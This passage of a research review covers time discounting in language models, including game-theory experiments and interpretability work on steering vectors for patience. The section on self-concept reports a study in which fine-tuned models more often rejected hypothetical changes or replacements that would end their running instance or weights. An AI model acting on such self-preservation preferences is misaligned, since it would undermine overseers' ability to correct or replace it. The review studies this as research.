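| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
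| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash almost entirely stopped cooperating when cooperation was no longer advantageous. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out after two of the five phases. Two older models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, played only at 10% and 25%. Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 63.1% to 47.3%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%.

These rates are hard to compare because the chance of ending also changes which situations arise. At a 75% chance of ending, about three-quarters of moves are opening moves, when nobody has defected yet. In comparable situations, GPT-4o mini did not appear to cooperate less as the chance of ending rose. When it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, it cooperated again 15.5% of the time at a 10% chance of ending, 18.5% at 25% and 16.7% at 75%. When it had defected and its opponent had cooperated,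 it went back to cooperating 33% of the time at 10% and 56% at 25%, even though a shorter match gives less reason to do so. It probably cooperated more overall at 75% because it had fewer defections to respond to.

The same problem affects the smaller drop in Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation. After mutual cooperation, it cooperated again 99.2% of the time when each round had a 10% chance of ending the match, and 98.1% of the time when the chance was 25%. Much of the fall in its overall cooperation rate, from 85.2% to 76.8%, may therefore have come from shorter matches and different opponents. At 75%, it never cooperated after any kind of round. If it expected opponents to punish defection permanently, these choices imply a discount factor d of at least 0.67 per round. They don't narrow d further, because a perfectly patient player would have made the same choices.

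The models explained each move before making it, and Payne and Alloui-Cros used two other language models to code a tenth of these explanations. Where the coders agreed, Gemini models referred to how long the match might last in 65% of explanations at 10%, 55% at 25% and 99% at 75%. OpenAI's models did so in 58% of explanations at 10% and 43% at 25%, and in 3 of only 10 explanations at 75%.

Mentioning the horizon didn't always affect the choice. GPT-4o mini once noted the 75% chance of ending and then cooperated because this "could foster trust". Gemini mentioned the horizon at 75% and still cooperated in only one coded case, where it had miscalculated the expected length of the match as 4 rounds instead of 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that such mistakes show that the written reasoning shapes the decision. Gemini's error fits that view, but it is a single case. They also ran each main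 setting only once, though chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 76.8% to 2.2%.

### A comparison with people

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) gave six models a version of the prisoner's dilemma that Dal Bó had used with people in 2005. In some sessions, players knew the chance of another round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75. In others, they knew the game would last exactly 1, 2 or 4 rounds, matching the average lengths in the first set. With these payoffs, cooperating can be the better choice only if the chance of another round is above about 0.54.

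The table shows the percentage of moves that were cooperative.

| Players | Chance 0 | Chance 0.5 | Chance 0.75 | Exactly 1 round | Exactly 2 rounds | Exactly 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.2 | 27.4 | 37.6 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.2 | 48.4 | 36.6 | 21.9 | 37.5 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.1 | 22.7 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 21.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 98.7 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 30.5 |
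| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.5 | 65.2 | 65.9 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 40.6 |
| o1 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

People cooperated about four times as often when the chance of continuing was 0.75 as when it was 0, and none of the models showed a similar steady rise. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated more at 0.5 than at 0, but less at 0.75 than at 0.5. Yet 0.75 was the only one of these chances at which a selfish player could gain by cooperating.

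Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 100% of the time when the game was described as having a zero chance of another round, but 37.5% of the time when it was described as having exactly one round, even though the two games are the same. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models react to wording about the future even when no more rounds will follow. This seems right for the two Claude models, but the other four cooperated about 9% of the time on average under both descriptions.

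The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated. They may have given later rounds little weight, expected their partners to defect, or applied the well-known solution to the one-round game. These results are consistent with all three explanations.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also responded little to the chance of another round. In its own experiment, people played against GPT-5.2 with that chance fixed at 0.8, so the experiment doesn't show whether newer models are more sensitive to it. Most models in the job-search experiment also showed no significant response to the stated chance of dying.

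### Announced last rounds

Announcing the last round should have the largest effect, because it reduces the chance of continuing to zero. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length. In the paper's ten-round games, some models still cooperated in the last round most of the time, and their written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit.

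*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter model responded to the overall length of a game but usually contributed its normal amount in an announced last round, when people partly reduce their contributions. The paper cites evidence that leading models defect in the last round, so the result may not hold for more capable models.

Patience can't explain why a model cooperates in the last round, because there are no later rounds to benefit from. Models that do this probably also cooperate in earlier rounds partly for reasons other than patience, such as a habit of cooperating.

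A decline in cooperation towards the end isn't clear evidence of foresight either. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes games in which three agents had mostly stopped cooperating by the final rounds. They may have anticipated the end or reacted to one another's defections.

In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by giving models the same scripted records of past rounds, or none, and asking for a single choice. They told the models in one prompt that this was the last round, and in the other that there was a 99% chance of another round. They tested three versions of each of seven open models: the pretrained version, one tuned on example answers, and one tuned further on preferences or rewards.

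The table shows how many percentage points more often the models cooperated when the game was likely to continue.

| Game | Pretrained | Tuned on examples | Tuned further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking less from a shared resource | +6.2 | +14.0 | +25.1 |
| Contributing to a shared pool | −0.1 | +2.5 | −3.9 |
| Paying to benefit other players | −0.8 | +5.5 | +4.4 |

In the shared-resource game, the response grew with each stage of tuning, which suggests that tuning can make models more sensitive to information about the future. But the models contributed to the shared pool about 74% of the time in an announced last round and 73% when the game was likely to continue, even though keeping the contribution always earns more in a last round. If the models had learned a general rule to give the future less weight when the game is likely to end, these contributions should also have changed.

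The two prompts differed in other ways. Only the prompt for a continuing game told the model to maximise its long-run points and mentioned that other players would see its action in future rounds. The chance of continuing may therefore account for only part of the difference in results.

If a prompt doesn't specify when the game ends, the model has to rely on its own expectations. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) ran 15-round games without telling the models how long they would last, and the models cooperated about 90% of the time. The paper first compared this with the prediction for a game with a known last round, then corrected the comparison because cooperation can be rational for a player who expects the game to continue. With the paper's payoffs, which match those in the first table, cooperation is rational for a patient player facing an unforgiving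 opponent if the player believes the chance of another round is at least 50%. But some models also cooperate in announced last rounds, so their cooperation here is weak evidence of what they expected.

### What models say about their own ending

These games test how models respond when a game may end, but a game can end without the model ending. To discount the future based on its own chance of continuing, a model would need some idea of what counts as itself and how long that will last. It would also have to value later outcomes less because it might not be there for them.

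Models' remarks about conversations ending are weak evidence of how likely they think they are to continue, or of whether this affects their choices. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has occasionally expressed concern about the end of a conversation. It may sometimes identify with the running instance, or it may be repeating ideas from human writing about AI. In the tournament, GPT-4o mini mentioned a likely ending in its explanation but still acted as if it made no difference.

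There is also no agreement on what a model should count as itself. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) contrasts two views. One is that a language model's mind begins and ends with a running instance, and the other is that it belongs to the underlying model and extends across instances. The end of a conversation could be final on the first view but may hardly matter on the second.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether changing what a model takes "I" to mean changes what it says it would choose. They fine-tuned five open models on short dialogues that defined "I" as the model's weights, its running instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues explained what would count as the end of each, but never said that ending was bad.

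The models then answered hypothetical questions about proposed changes. Each trained version became more likely to reject a change that would end the thing it identified with. On average, these rejection rates rose by 52 percentage points for the running instance, 45 for the weights, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Most of the models' other rejection rates fell, so they did not become more resistant to change in general.

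Another question was whether a maintainer should replace the current copy with an identical one running elsewhere. The original models approved 47% of the time. Models trained to identify with their weights, which the replacement would preserve, approved 74% of the time, and those trained to identify with the running instance, which it would end, approved 11% of the time.

If a model discounts later rewards because it expects to end, it could be more patient when it identifies with its weights than with a single conversation, since a conversation usually ends long before the weights go out of use. Hao and Ho did not test this, because none of their questions offered a choice between a sooner and a later reward. All the choices were also hypothetical, so they show only stated preferences.

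### A direct test

A direct test would offer the same choice between a sooner and a later reward while varying only the model's stated chance of continuing. For example, the model could earn 10 points for a user now or 12 after five turns. The prompt would state the chance that the model continues after each turn and whether the user still gets the later points if the model stops.

| What happens to the later points if the model stops | 99.9% chance of continuing per turn | 80% chance of continuing per turn |
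|---|---|---|
| The user loses them | Wait | Take the 10 |
| The user still gets them on the same date | Wait | Wait, unless the model gives less weight to what happens after it stops |

In the first row, any model that tries to earn the user as many points as possible should respond to the chance of continuing. If that chance is 80% per turn, the model has a one-in-three chance of lasting five turns, so the later points are worth about 3.9 on average. This row mainly tests whether the model understands and uses the stated chance. In the second row, the delay and the user's reward are the same whether or not the model continues. If the model switches to the 10 points when it is likely to stop, it may be discounting the later reward because it might not be running when the reward arrives.

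The model could also be reacting to the mention of an ending, as the Claude models seem to have done when the chance of another round was zero. Researchers could check this by giving the same warning about an unrelated program. They should also specify whether the conversation, the running instance or the weights would end, and leave the other two in place.

The same test could help estimate how likely a model thinks it is to continue when the prompt doesn't say. Researchers would again use the case where the user loses the later points if the model stops, and find the reward five turns later that the model values as much as 10 points now. Suppose this is 11 points when the model is certain to continue, but 14.2 when the prompt doesn't mention continuation. The first answer implies a discount factor of about 0.98 per turn from impatience alone. The ratio of the two answers implies that the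 model acts as if it had a 95% chance of continuing after each turn, because (11/14.2)^(1/5) is about 0.95.

This estimate would be meaningful only if the model also responded sensibly to stated chances of continuing. If it gave the same answer at 80% as at 99.9%, researchers could not use its choices without a stated chance to infer how long it expected to continue.

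## Evidence from inside the model

A model's choices alone can't show whether it weighs time or follows another rule that gives the same answers. Researchers with access to the weights can look for network activity that tracks time, then change that activity. If the model's choices change too, the activity helps produce them.

### How researchers look inside

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Within each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP processes each token separately.

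Probing means training a simple classifier on a model's activations to predict something about the text, such as whether an answer takes a short-term or long-term view. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts that lead to different choices, and copy some activations from the first run into the second. If the choice in the second run moves towards the choice in the first, the copied activations affect the choice.

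A steering vector is a direction in the space of a model's activations, usually the average activation for one kind of text minus the average for another. Researchers add a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs and see whether the answers change.

### Where time enters the choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used all these methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that often chose money due after its deadline. The model has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35.

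Researchers trained probes on pairs of answers without time words, such as one about troubleshooting and one about building a team's skills. At layer 26, the probe classified 99.2% of unseen answers correctly. It also scored above 95% on answers with explicit dates, while probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. But accuracy was already about 80% at layer 0, before the network had done much processing, so much of it probably comes from the answers' wording.

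The patching experiments used investment choices. In one pair of prompts, the model chose $20,000 in 6 months when it had an 8-month deadline, and $500,000 in 10 years when it had none. Its preference in each run was measured as its score for the earlier payment minus its score for the later one. Copying activations from the deadline run into the other run recovered about 5% of the difference between the two preferences at layer 18 and about 50% at layer 19.

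Across 71 pairs, the attention block in layer 24 had the largest effect of any single attention or MLP block. Replacing its activations removed about 56% of the difference between the two runs.

Probing, patching and two approximations of patching that need less compute all pointed to layers 17 to 35, a broad range that covers more than half of the network. The attention parts of layers 21 to 24 are a narrower range, but they may not be specific to preferences. Layer 24 also mattered when the model judged whether a goal, such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef, was short-term or long-term. Probes in the same region could also detect errors in a chain of arithmetic with about 95% accuracy.

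Most of the patching evidence also concerns deadlines. A deadline determines whether money arrives in time to be useful, not how much less it is worth for arriving later. Only 10 of the 71 pairs had no deadline in either prompt, so there is much less evidence about the model's default time preference than the total suggests. In those 10 pairs, the effect came mainly from attention at layers 21 and 22, and the MLP parts that mattered in the other pairs did little.

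Rios-Sialer and colleagues also patched models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Patching attention had the largest effect 60% to 70% of the way through each network, so the location seems fairly consistent. Changing one layer's attention had a much smaller peak effect on the larger models' choices (0.2 to 0.3) than on the smallest model's (about 0.9).

### From a time horizon to a preference

Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded the model's activations on 4,588 investment prompts to see how it represents time. The deadlines ranged from one second to five centuries, and some prompts had none. The researchers found the directions in which the activations varied most and plotted the prompts along them. The prompts lay along a curve, in order of time horizon.

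This order was present throughout the prompt, but short horizons lay at one end of the main axis at some tokens and at the opposite end at others. The direction of the order became stable only when the user's turn ended.

The chat format places four tokens between the user's text and the model's reply: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens a new turn, and the word "assistant". At the end-of-turn marker, the model's internal representations were ordered by time horizon, but those for prompts that led to short-term and long-term choices still overlapped. By the word "assistant", they had separated into two groups, so the preference was readable before the model had written anything. The attention output changed in a similar way over these tokens, which suggests that attention helps turn information about the horizon into a choice.

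The plots are only suggestive, because reducing 2,560 dimensions to two or three can distort shapes. Rios-Sialer and colleagues present them as descriptive and advise caution about the curve. The deadline also influences the choice, so the two groups may partly reflect differences between the prompts.

### Steering towards later outcomes

Rios-Sialer and colleagues built their steering vector from 300 pairs of answers that contained no time words. They subtracted the average layer-26 activations for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones, scaled the result to length 1, and added a multiple of it to the model's activations at various layers.

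The effect of steering was measured on 20 new prompts. The score is the average log-probability per token that the model gave to the long-term answers minus the average for the short-term answers, and it was 0.17 without steering.

| Layer where they added the vector | Score at strength 20 | Score at strength 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.72 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| 21 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| 22 | 0.68 | 1.39 |
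| 23 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| 24 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
| 25 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 26 | 0.40 | not reported |

At layer 22 and strength 50, the score rose by 1.22, so the relative odds of the long-term answer rose by a factor of about 3.4 (e^1.22) per token. This does not necessarily mean the model chose that answer 3.4 times as often. If both answers were ten tokens long, the same change would multiply the odds of the whole answer by about 200,000.

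Steering also changed the model's answers to 13 open questions. Steering in one direction produced answers about resilience and redesign, while steering in the other produced answers about urgent next steps. At strength 60, the output became incoherent. A change in theme doesn't necessarily mean a change in time preference, since a model could write more about strategy without valuing next year's money any differently.

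Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested this more directly on Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family. They also built their vectors from short-term and long-term answers, but then asked the model whether a user should take one sum now or another later. The delays ranged from one hour to ten years, and for each one they estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be before the model would recommend waiting.

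| Steering at layer 40 | Average multiple needed to wait | Share of answers that favoured waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term, strength 128 | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Towards the long term, strength 128 | 1.12 | 80.4% |

Depending on the layer, the multiple was 4.6 to 14.5 times as high under short-term steering as under long-term steering. Random vectors of the same size gave ratios between 0.39 and 1.69 that were not consistently above or below 1. This is good evidence that the vector captures something relevant to choices about delayed money, since its training examples included no such choices.

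The strongest pushes were very large, though: more than a third of the normal size of the activations. Moderate steering towards the long term also improved the model's travel plans on a set of commonsense checks, while the strongest push made them worse. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that their vector may capture abstraction or urgency as well as time. They did not compare steering with telling the model to think long-term.

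### Why the best layer to read was not the best to change

In the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe worked best at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. This is probably because a probe can detect a preference after the network has largely formed it, when a change has less influence on the answer. Steering at layer 19 or 20 alters the information that attention uses at layers 21 to 24, whereas steering at layer 26 comes too late to do this. The patching results fit this account, because recovery first rose sharply at layer 19.

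The size of the activations may also contribute. In Qwen3-32B, their average size grew from 202 at layer 24 to 355 at layer 48, so a push of fixed strength is relatively weaker in later layers. If the smaller model is similar, the same push would have more effect in earlier layers. But growth in activation size would probably cause a gradual decline, and the effect at strength 50 fell by a fifth between layers 22 and 23.

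In Qwen3-32B, by contrast, the best layer for steering came after the best layers for probing. Steering changed the most choices between short-term and long-term answers at layer 44, while probes based on the steering direction were most accurate at layer 24 for answers with time words and layer 32 for answers without them. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where steering will work, and researchers have to test both.

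### When changing risk changes patience

Steering a model along a vector for one preference can also affect another. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, trained a probe on risk-averse and risk-seeking answers from several models, which gave them a direction in the activations that ordered the models' choices between lotteries. Steering a model towards risk seeking lowered its implied discount rate, and steering it towards risk aversion raised the rate. Leng and Nguyen note that people tend to show the opposite pattern, with risk aversion going with more patience. The same steering had only a weak effect on how models shared money, and the effect varied between models, so the direction does not seem to control economic choices in general.

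This could mean that the models represent risk and patience together. But the implied discount rate could also change while patience stays the same, because many measures assume that value rises in proportion to the amount of money. Goli and Singh make this assumption, as does the formula behind the Kirby questionnaire. A risk-averse chooser usually gets less value from each extra dollar, and so needs a larger payment to make waiting worthwhile.

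Suppose three choosers all multiply the value of next year's outcomes by 0.9, but value money differently.

| Value of x dollars | Sum in one year that matches $100 now | Discount rate an observer would infer |
|---|---|---|
| x² (risk-seeking) | $105 | 5.4% |
| x (risk-neutral) | $111 | 11.1% |
| √x (risk-averse) | $123 | 23.5% |

The choosers are equally patient, but the inferred rates differ by more than a factor of four, in the same direction as Leng and Nguyen's result.

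Doubt about the later payment could have a similar effect. Suppose a model is choosing between $100 now and $120 later. It gives full weight to the future but thinks there is a 10% chance that the $120 will never arrive. If it is risk-neutral, it values the later payment at $108, so it waits. If it values money at its square root, the later payment is worth 0.9 × √120, or about 9.86, while $100 now is worth 10. It takes the $100 even though it has no preference for earlier rewards.

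Any study that infers patience from choices about money alone may also be measuring risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse, to degrees that varied between developers. That variation could explain some of the differences between models' discount rates. Moghimi and colleagues' investment agents showed the same problem. An agent that disliked risk but didn't discount usually bought the early goal, as an impatient agent might.

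To check whether steering changes a model's patience or only how it values extra money, researchers could offer the steered model both lotteries and guaranteed payments at different dates. They could use its lottery choices to estimate how it values extra money, then recalculate its discount rate. If the rate still changed under steering, a change in patience would be the better explanation. Researchers should also test whether a vector meant to make a model more patient changes how much risk it takes.

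### Did training on long horizons create the direction?

Most of the detailed evidence on time comes from one 4-billion-parameter model. The experiments that patched its preferences or plotted how it represents time horizons used only investment prompts. Cook and colleagues found steering less reliable in the job search, so it may be less reliable in other tasks too.

The texts used to build the vectors are another weakness. An answer about troubleshooting differs from one about building skills in more ways than time horizon. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, derived two of their three risk vectors for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct from the model's choices between gambles. A time vector built from choices between sooner and later rewards would be closer to the preference researchers want to study.

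Even a very reliable vector would not show how the model acquired it. Pretraining text contains many discussions of quick fixes and long-term plans, and representing the difference would help a network predict that text. The vector could therefore exist before any reinforcement learning. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did not test this because they left out the pretrained version of their model.

To find out, researchers could compare saved versions of an open model from each stage of training, as they would to isolate one stage's effect on the discount rate. They would also train probes and build vectors for each version separately, then test each vector in the other versions. The table gives the most likely explanation for some possible results.

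| Pretrained version | After reinforcement learning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The probe works and steering changes choices | No change | Pretraining created the direction and its link to choices |
| The probe works but steering does little | Steering changes choices | Later training strengthened the link to choices |
| The probe fails | The probe works and steering changes choices | Later training created the direction |

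Any change between these two versions could also come from instruction tuning, so researchers should include the version saved just before reinforcement learning.

To test the training horizon itself, researchers could train two copies of that version that differ only in episode length or γ, then give both new choices between sooner and later rewards. Suppose the copy with the longer horizon waited more often, and its activations lay further towards the long-term end of the direction. If steering its activations back by that distance removed the difference in choices, this would be good evidence that the longer horizon had made the model more patient by shifting its activations along that direction.
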